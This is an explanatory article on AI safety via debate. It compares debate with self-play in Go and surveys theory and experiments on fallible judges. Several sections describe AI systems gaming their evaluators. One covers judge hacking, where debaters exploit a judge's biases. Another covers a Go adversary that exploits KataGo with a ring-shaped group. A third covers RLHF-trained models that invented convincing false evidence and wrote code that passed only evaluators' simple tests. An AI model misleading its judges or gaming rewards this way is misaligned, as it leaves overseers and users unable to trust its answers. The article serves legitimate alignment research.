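# AI safety via debate as self-play with a fallible human judge

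## Self-play in games and in debate

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They took the training method, self-play, from board games. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself, and by 2018 this had produced programs that beat the best human Go players.

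The rules of Go determine who won, but in a debate a person decides, or a model standing in for a person, and this judge can be wrong, biased or talked into the wrong verdict. A game whose result nobody can dispute is a useful starting point for seeing how much that might matter.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. Its predecessors began by studying the games of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

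1. The program plays both sides of a game. A neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search procedure uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The search usually picks a stronger move than the network would have picked alone.
2. When the game ends, the program scores the final board by the rules. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.
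3. The program updates the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, v the result that the network predicted, π the search's move probabilities and p the network's own. In other words, the network's first guesses move towards what the search found, and its predictions move towards what happened.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of 25,000 games.

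In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day of training.

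### Why an even match teaches the most

Self-play works partly because it creates a curriculum, a sequence of challenges that suits the learner at each stage. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game whatever they try, so they can't learn from the results which of their moves were better. They also can't learn this by playing only against a toddler, because they win every game.

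The Elo model, the rating system used in chess, can quantify this. It gives the probability P of beating an opponent as an S-shaped function of the difference between the two players' ratings. The slope of that curve, which is how much a small gain in skill changes the chance of winning, is proportional to P(1 − P). This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time, so the same small improvement changes the stronger player's chance of winning roughly 25 times less. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the point that training against a much weaker opponent yields no learning signal, while training against a sequence of ever stronger opponents maintains the signal.

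The same expression appears when language models are trained on mathematics problems with rewards set by an automatic check against the known answer (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR). *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how much there is to learn from a problem that the model solves with probability p. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), so it peaks at a 50% success rate, and there is nothing to learn at 0% or 100%. Models trained only on problems of medium difficulty gained up to 12% on a benchmark in less than half the usual training steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for the speed of learning, which in its model varies with p(1 − p) raised to the power 3/2. It also covers a case closer to debate, in which the checker makes one kind of mistake more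 often than the other. The most instructive difficulty then shifts away from 50% but stays in the middle range.

Developers who train a model on fixed problems have to find problems of medium difficulty and keep replacing them as the model improves. Self-play avoids this work because the learner plays against a copy of itself, which is about as good as it is. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how each round makes the system slightly stronger, which also improves the next round's games.

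*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of training opponent matters. Patwa trained one agent to play the four-player card game Big 2 against its current self, one against its own earlier versions, and one against a fixed rule-based program. Each agent then played against that same program, where an average result would be winning 25% of games. The agent trained against its current self won 43.5%, the one trained against its earlier versions won 40.6%, and the one trained only against the rule-based program won 37.8%. It is striking that the last agent did worst even though it had trained against the test opponent, but these are single training runs, so the gaps could partly be luck.

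### What the rules supply

Self-play needs a way to decide who won, and the rules of Go provide an extremely good one. A computer can score the final board instantly, and the same position always gets the same score. Players can affect the score only through the stones on the board, since there is no judge to persuade.

Human scoring conventions in Go do not give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that a program can apply to any position. This scoring stays reliable however strong the player becomes, because it has no flaws to exploit.

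### Cycling and adversarial opponents

Self-play can fail even with a perfect verdict. One known problem is cycling, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about a program for the video game StarCraft II, explains with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock trains against itself and learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each switch improves its play against the latest opponent, but the agent ends up with its original strategy.

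Balduzzi and colleagues showed that any two-player game of this general kind is a sum of two parts. In the transitive part, players have ratings and the player with the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, every player's wins against some opponents exactly offset their losses against others. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part but can cycle without progress on the cyclic part. The size of the cyclic part depends on the game. Silver and colleagues saw no such oscillation in AlphaGo Zero. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, ran a tournament of 50 agents in the card game Exploding Kittens and looked at every group of three among the best 20. In 15% of these groups, each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other. The agent that won the most games ranked eighth by the number of opponents it beat.

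The usual remedy is to widen the pool of opponents. For StarCraft II, DeepMind found that playing against a mixture of all past versions was not enough, so it built a "league" that included agents trained only to expose the main agent's flaws. Irving and colleagues saw a similar danger for debate. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest opponents because they no longer meet any, and then start losing when dishonesty reappears.

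The other problem is that a superhuman program can still have exploitable weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which was trained by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The same adversary loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo then fails to detect that the group is about to be captured. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

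Patching the hole turned out to be difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training games. The original adversary then never won, but after some further training against the patched program its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. A fresh adversary still won 81% of games against the final defender, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
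- They also replaced the type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. The ring trick worked on the new one too.

With the network type ruled out, they consider self-play itself a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

Go programs never fooled the scorer, so their failures had other causes. A debater can likewise turn out badly for reasons unrelated to the judge, and a fallible judge adds another way to fail.

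### How a debate works

In the basic game that Irving and colleagues propose, both players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each player is trained to maximize its chance of winning.

Their running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to know about passports beforehand or go through every fact about both places, because the players picked out the one line of argument that decided the question. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a particular move was good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Irving and colleagues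 therefore describe the Go program AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, as a debate in which the rules of Go have replaced the human judge.

If the judge ends up 80% confident that Alice is right, Alice receives r = 0.8 and Bob receives 1 − r = 0.2. If the judge only names a winner, r is 1 or 0. The rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make them add up to zero, as in a strictly zero-sum game, without changing what either player wants. Anything that helps Alice hurts Bob by the same amount, so Bob has a reason to expose any mistake of Alice's that the judge can recognise.

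Debate comes in two forms, and the difference matters for training. In the symmetric form, as in the vacation example, two players defend rival answers and the judge picks between them. In the other form, a proposer defends an answer and a critic tries to get the judge to reject it, without having to offer another. Irving and colleagues use this second form in their theoretical analysis, where Alice tries to get the judge to say yes and Bob tries to get the judge to say no.

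In the symmetric form, the judge compares two answers, so a poor answer can win against a worse one. With a proposer and a critic, the proposer has to convince the judge that its answer is good. The two roles also involve different jobs, so self-play no longer guarantees an even match. If the proposer is right 95% of the time and the judge can usually tell, the critic will lose almost every round and learn slowly, even if the same model plays both roles.

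Researchers often test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge unopposed.

### Training with debate and consulting a debate

People use the word "debate" for two different practices. In one, a judge listens to a debate to reach an answer, and nobody has to train anything on the verdict. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports on two 2024 studies, by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that mostly tested this practice by measuring whether a weaker judge gets more answers right after hearing two stronger models argue.

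Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train a model, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Once training is over, the debates can stop, and the model answers users' questions with no opponent or judge present.

A judge can therefore be good enough for deciding a single debate but not for training debaters, or the reverse. Any mistake the judge makes can mislead someone who relies on a single debate. In training, random errors tend to average out over thousands of verdicts, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic errors. A judge who is right 80% of the time in a one-off test may or may not stay that accurate after the debaters have spent a whole training run learning how the judge decides.

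Training also needs many verdicts, so the judge is usually a model. Even 50,000 debates, about 1% of the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played, would take a human judge more than 8,000 hours at ten minutes each, or about four years of full-time work. Irving and colleagues suggested collecting a limited number of human verdicts and training a model to predict them, so that the model could judge most of the debates. They thought this model could be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can check the model by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), its announcement of the idea, OpenAI likewise expected the judges to be humans or models trained on sparse human judgements.

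In most training runs the judge model also stays fixed while the players learn. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their small experiment with images of digits. To train it alongside the players, they would have had to give it the right answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Using a fixed model as the judge restores some of what the rules of Go provided. Its verdicts are easy to obtain, and it can give the same verdict every time it reads the same debate. But the players influence it through arguments, which can mislead it. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that self-play had no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements, and that its record in Go was a practical success. This leaves open which of self-play's benefits remain when the winner is whoever convinces the judge.

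## The case that an opponent makes up for a weak judge

The most optimistic view is that self-play can still teach the right skill, because judging a debate is much easier than answering the question alone. Irving and colleagues argue that the judge only has to recognise a good refutation once the opponent, who is rewarded for finding one, has pointed it out, even if the judge could not have worked out the answer.

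### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The argument assumes that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which might hold for only some questions and judges.

One reason to think an opponent can make up for a weak judge is that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* illustrates this with a game in which two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The players can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the photo shows a cat and that a small rectangle is centred on its green eye. Bob, who has claimed it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show up at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie, and eventually the two disagree about the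 colour of a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. The team played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but left formal experiments for later.

If the premise holds, a player who gives a false answer will lose to a strong opponent, who finds the flaw and shows it to the judge, so the player does better by giving a true answer. The opponent's best strategy is to attack any real flaw or, if there is none, to give the same answer, which the rules allow. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

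The judge can be wrong for most of the debate without doing any harm, because only the final opinion sets the reward. In the vacation example, the judge might change sides after every statement. But the judge must award the win to a player who refutes one of the opponent's claims, even if the opponent's other claims were good. Since any claim could be attacked, a player has to get all of them right, even though the judge only has to examine one.

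### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them, offers an idealised version of this argument. In this version, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes solutions for it to check, it can settle the questions in NP, a class that probably contains much harder problems. A second AI that attacks the solution extends the range of questions the judge can settle, and so does each additional round of argument. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play lets this judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve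 with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of counting prime numbers to show how an opponent helps a weak judge. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime.

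The judge may not have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. One player writes out every step of the computation that the judge would have done, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. For an input of a million bits, the judge inspects around 20 bits.

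### What "optimal play" and "correct judge" assume

Optimal play means that both players always find the best available argument, however much computation that takes. Real models have limited computation, so an honest player may be unable to find the flaw in a long, confusing argument (the problem of obfuscated arguments). The theorem also assumes a judge who has little time but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They suggest that above some threshold of judging skill, only the players' abilities limit debate, but they don't know whether people are above it. People might hold on to a false belief whatever the opposing player says against it.

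Even if an honest winning strategy exists, the players have to learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly analyses players who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the players have to work this out from the verdicts. One problem they find is that the critic may give up too easily. Any critic loses every round against a proposer who is always right, so a critic who considers only the worst case has no reason to argue rather than concede. A proposer who happens to start with a wrong answer and a weak argument may then never lose, and so never change its answer. Training each player to minimise its regret, meaning how much worse it did than it could have done, prevents this in their example.

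But they also construct a case in which regret-minimising opponents get half of the answers wrong in the worst case, whereas two cooperating players make at most one mistake. Even when the players cooperate, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause disproportionately many mistakes. The comparison doesn't settle how to train real models, because the cooperating players are assumed to want to be right. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both players for honesty but worried that the players would collude on consistent lies, since nobody can specify in advance what counts as honest.

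*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result with a different model, in which opposed debaters send a judge messages that have no direct effect on the debaters' payoffs. The judge's error rate is the same as it would be without the debate. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information because the senders want to persuade. The contrast with the prime-counting debate suggests that an opponent helps most when the argument ends in something the judge can check.

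### A first test with a fallible judge

Irving and colleagues also tried debate with a judge that makes many mistakes, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. The honest player named the correct digit and the liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time, up to a total of six or four. They could not lie about pixels, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

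These figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the judge now chose between two digits instead of ten. But the liar also had an advantage, because the game was repeated with all nine wrong digits and the liar won if any of them fooled the judge. A second version of the experiment allows a fairer comparison, because the judge chose among all ten digits. The liar didn't have to commit to a digit, and any wrong choice by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy still rose, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

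The players in this experiment chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game, with no learning involved. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move and used the judge network itself to determine who would win. The result is therefore evidence about strong play against a known judge, but it does not show whether training would discover such play.

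When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. In the debates with commitment, they were concentrated on 8 and 9, and the liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily. This was probably because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a line. The opponent corrected most of the judge's errors, but the liar found the ones that the opponent couldn't correct.

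### Giving the honest side a strategy it can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest player has unlimited computation. In its protocols, the honest player needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and can win even if the dishonest player's computation is unlimited. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out its whole solution, the critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

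They then describe the protocol as a zero-sum game in which the proposer's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and the critic gets the rest. The protocol comes with two numbers, c above one half and s below one half:

- If the answer is correct, an honest proposer can get a payoff of at least c, whatever the critic does.
- If the answer is wrong, an honest critic can keep the proposer's payoff down to s, so the critic gets at least 1 − s.

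The side with the truth can therefore always secure more than half of the reward. Self-play needs this guarantee because it gives a player who maximises its reward a reason to learn the honest strategy. The guarantee covers only problems whose solutions people could check step by step, given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this narrower range of problems as a drawback of limiting the players' computation.

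The protocol also has a version for judges who answer partly at random, for example because different people disagree about the same question. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, the proposer estimates the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If the critic disputes the estimate, the judge asks many people, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

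Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, provided that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the final result. The number of ratings needed depends on a constant K that measures this effect, not on the length of the work. That number can still be large, since the formula in the proof gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step when K = 1.

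In this protocol, people's answers define what is correct. If 75% of people wrongly see a flaw in a study, 75% is the right estimate and the proposer wins by giving it. The protocol can therefore handle random error but not systematic error that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

More recent work strengthens the guarantee of honesty without removing this limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most papers on the subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds do, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting the claim don't, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion,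 so Bob can win by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

Under these rules, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, but exposing a lie can still take many debates. If each paper's reliability depends on further evidence in the same way, Bob's guaranteed chance falls by a factor of four at every level, to about one in a thousand after five levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgement works.

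### When the truth wins and when it doesn't

The judge's limited attention can cause failures even if the judge reasons well. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple game in which the answer depends on a set of facts. Each player reveals N of them, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but does not take into account that the players chose which facts to reveal.

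An honest player wins if they can reveal every fact that the answer depends on. If they are even one fact short, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether all 11 parts of a machine work, and each player can show the judge ten parts. All the parts work, but the judge assumes that each one is broken until shown otherwise. The honest player shows ten working parts, the dishonest player avoids the eleventh and talks about something irrelevant, and the judge concludes that the machine is broken. A dishonest player can also stall by raising objections that each take several turns to answer.

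Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of a car. Each player then presents its strongest evidence, and the remaining error depends on the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to present. Debate also does well if some facts matter much more than others, because the players can settle the important ones first. For one such case, Kovařík and Carey prove that the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary. With 25 arguments per player, that is about 3% of L.

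"AI safety via debate" also suggests a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this. With four pixels and a liar who didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving last and 51.0% when moving first. When the liar had to commit, those rates rose to 86.7% and 83.8%, so the order mattered less and the judge was right much more often.

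### Ngo's argument and Yudkowsky's objection

Debates between people often fail to reach the truth. Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, says that he used to find debate impractical for this reason, but came to think that the comparison with human debates is misleading. Like Irving and colleagues, he compares debate to Go. One line of argument between very strong debaters can be evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue, just as one game between very strong players is good evidence about who was ahead at the start. Human debaters aren't strong enough for their debates to provide this evidence. A closer comparison would be a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. The judge could then fairly treat even small errors as deliberate lies. An honest player would sometimes lose over an innocent mistake, but AI systems can repeat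 the debate many times so that these losses average out.

Ngo also draws on cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and evaluate their arguments. People have still used it to understand complex science. Ngo takes this as a sign that debate could lead towards the truth even if the incentives are somewhat wrong, particularly if the aim is only to detect catastrophes.

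Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raised the main objection in the discussion below the essay. He argued that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved to withstand persuasion by other people, and will fail under a much more powerful search. A judge's rating of an argument is its true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest-rated argument selects for error as well as quality. In one of his examples, the error has ten times the variance of the quality, so an argument that scores 11 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other 10 points are error. The harder an AI searches for high ratings, the more likely it is to find arguments that exploit the judge in ways nobody foresaw.

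Ngo agreed. He hoped that debate would raise the complexity of arguments that people can judge reliably, and that it would fail only after it had helped researchers find a better method, but he said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Another commenter, William_S, suggested having people judge each step of an argument separately, as they could with a mathematical proof, so that the judge never faces anything too complex. Charlie Steiner doubted that debate is fair in the way Go is, because no Go move can change the board so that the opponent has no way to win.

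Yudkowsky's example has a single AI and no opponent. In a debate, an equally capable player has a reason to expose the trick, and Irving and colleagues rely on this when they discuss attempts to manipulate the judge. This defence only works if a judge who has fallen for the trick can still recognise the opponent's explanation of it.

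## The case that players will learn to exploit the judge

Debaters earn their reward by winning the verdict, whether or not it is correct, so training will reinforce anything that persuades the judge. For example, if the judge tends to believe long answers, debaters can learn to write long answers. Researchers call it judge hacking when debaters win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

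Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, treat it as judge hacking when the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth falls during training. The correlation is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The share of correct verdicts would be a less reliable measure. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is also right 75% of the time, without telling good answers from bad.

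How much there is to exploit depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Random errors slow learning down

Let v be the correct verdict, which is 1 if the proposer deserves to win and 0 if not. Suppose the judge gives the opposite verdict with probability e, whatever the players say. The proposer's expected reward is then

(1 − e)v + e(1 − v) = e + (1 − 2e)v.

As long as e is below one half, the proposer does better by deserving to win. The critic's chance of winning is one minus the proposer's, so the critic does better when the proposer deserves to lose. The noise adds a constant and shrinks the differences between strategies, but each player's best strategy stays the same. With e = 0.2, for example, a player who deserves to win every debate wins 80% of them, and a player who deserves to lose every debate wins 20%.

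Random errors by the judge increase the number of verdicts needed to tell a good strategy from a bad one. An error rate of e multiplies the gap between the two strategies by 1 − 2e, but single verdicts vary by chance about as much as before. Averaging reduces this variation only by the square root of the number of verdicts, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 times as many verdicts for a judge who errs 20% of the time and 25 times as many for one who errs 40% of the time. At 50% the verdicts contain no information, and above that they reward the worse strategy.

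*Rate or Fate?* reaches the same conclusion for models that learn from an imperfect automatic checker. The checker accepts wrong answers at rate FP and rejects correct ones at rate FN. The direction of learning depends on J = 1 − FP − FN, which equals 1 − 2e if both rates are e. In this theory, whenever J is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with perfect rewards, but training takes longer. This is consistent with an experiment in which a small language model learned to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The theory predicts that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as it does with perfect rewards. The formula above gives a fourfold increase in verdicts instead, because the theory follows the average update and ignores chance variation.

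In self-play, random error in the judge's verdicts slows both players' improvement, but they remain evenly matched and the same skills win. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging several verdicts on each debate. Kenton and colleagues collect eight and use the average as the reward. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all eight verdicts share.

### Systematic errors give players something else to learn

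*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely on any two answers that are equally correct. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, and a model can learn to produce that property.

The judge's error rate at the start of training doesn't show whether the errors are random or exploitable. A judge who errs at random in 5% of debates does little harm. A judge who accepts any answer containing a certain phrase may also start with a 5% error rate, because few answers contain the phrase. But a proposer can learn to put it in every answer.

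Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. When the checker systematically rejected certain correct answers, the effect was similar to random noise. Systematically accepting certain wrong answers could do more damage, causing accuracy to level off too early or collapse completely. This is probably because a model can get around a wrongful rejection by giving the correct answer in another form, whereas training reinforces a wrong answer that earns full reward. Debate may not have this asymmetry, because the critic wins whenever the judge wrongly rejects the proposer's answer, and so has a reason to learn what triggers such rejections.

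A bias doesn't always change who wins, however. As an illustration, suppose that the side with the correct answer wins with probability

P = σ(a · truth advantage + b · style advantage),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve like the one in the Elo model. The truth advantage is how much stronger this side's case is on the merits. The style advantage is how much more it has of whatever sways the judge for no good reason, such as length or a confident tone. The weights a and b describe how strongly the judge responds to each. With a = b = 1 and a truth advantage of 1:

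- If neither side uses style, the true side wins 73% of debates.
- If only the false side adds 2 units of style, the true side wins 27%.
- If both sides add 2 units, the true side wins 73% again.

A bias matters when one side can use it better than the other, or when the other side cannot answer it. The players' styles are more likely to cancel out in symmetric debate than in debate between a proposer and a critic. For example, a judge who is easily alarmed by confident objections helps the critic in every debate, and the proposer may have no equivalent advantage.

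Even a bias that cancels out can influence what the players learn. A small gain on the merits raises the chance of winning by a · P(1 − P) per unit, and a small gain in style raises it by b · P(1 − P), where P(1 − P) is the slope of σ. This slope is largest when P = 1/2, so an even match gives the strongest signal for both skills. Which skill the players develop depends on the judge's weights and on how hard each skill is to learn. Suppose the judge gives the merits five times as much weight as style, but a unit of style takes only a tenth as much training. The same amount of training then raises the chance of winning twice as much when it goes toward style.

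Once both players are as confident and long-winded as the judge could want, style might stop helping either of them, and they could only gain an advantage on the merits. But tricks could be easier to learn than the subject, because the same trick may work on every question. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. The gap between reward on the training problems and reward on new ones widened a lot for a model trained on known answers, but only a little for one trained on a judge's verdicts. They conclude that the ability to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than the ability to solve the problems.

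### Why a steady win rate says little

Win rates are a poor way to monitor self-play, because two copies of the same model each win about half of their debates whatever they are learning. In the illustration, if both players gain 3 units on the merits, or both gain 3 units of style, the difference between them is still zero and each wins 50%. A proposer and a critic may settle at some other win rate, which is just as hard to interpret.

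Kenton and colleagues tested whether players were improving by pairing proposers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. A Go program that beats its older versions has become better at winning under the actual rules, but a debate critic that has learned to bluff would also beat older proposers.

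To find out which skill has grown, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can measure proposer accuracy and judge accuracy separately. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems for this reason and kept the answers out of debate training. Developers would then have to assume that the results on mathematics also hold for questions without known answers.

### Biases that cancel when training compares answers

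The proposer can sometimes keep learning even while the critic misleads the judge. This is because many training algorithms have the model write several answers to the same question and compare their rewards within that group. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives each answer an advantage of

(r − m)/(s + ε),

where r is the answer's reward, m the group's average reward, s the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

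Proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls. Suppose a good answer would get a reward of 0.9 and a worse one 0.5, which puts them 0.2 above and below the average of 0.7. If the critic learns to raise frightening but baseless objections that lower every proposal's reward by 0.4, the rewards become 0.5 and 0.1. The verdicts are much worse, since a good answer that used to win 90% of the time now wins only half the time. But the two rewards are still 0.2 above and below their average, now 0.3, so the learning signal is unchanged.

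This protection fails if the critic becomes so persuasive that every proposal loses. Rewards can't go below zero, so the rewards in the group are then all the same and the proposer learns nothing. The critic may also hurt some answers more than others. If a correct answer contains more steps to quibble with, the critic might lower its reward from 0.9 to 0.2 and a worse answer's only from 0.5 to 0.3, and training would then favour the worse answer.

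The proposer's tricks don't cancel out at all, because some answers in the group use them and others don't. If a wrong answer that impresses the judge scores 0.8 and a plain correct one scores 0.6, training moves the proposer towards the wrong answer. This endangers users more directly, because they will receive the proposer's answers without a debate.

### What happened when models trained for human approval

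The best-known experiment on this danger, which had no opposing debater, comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, makes the model more correct or only more convincing.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs. During training, the reward came from a stand-in for human verdicts. For the stories, they tried one reward model that predicted people's verdicts on this task and another that predicted which of two chatbot replies users prefer in general. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest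 tests in the benchmark. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each comparison used 250 questions.

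| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's,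 so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more correct, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the other models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

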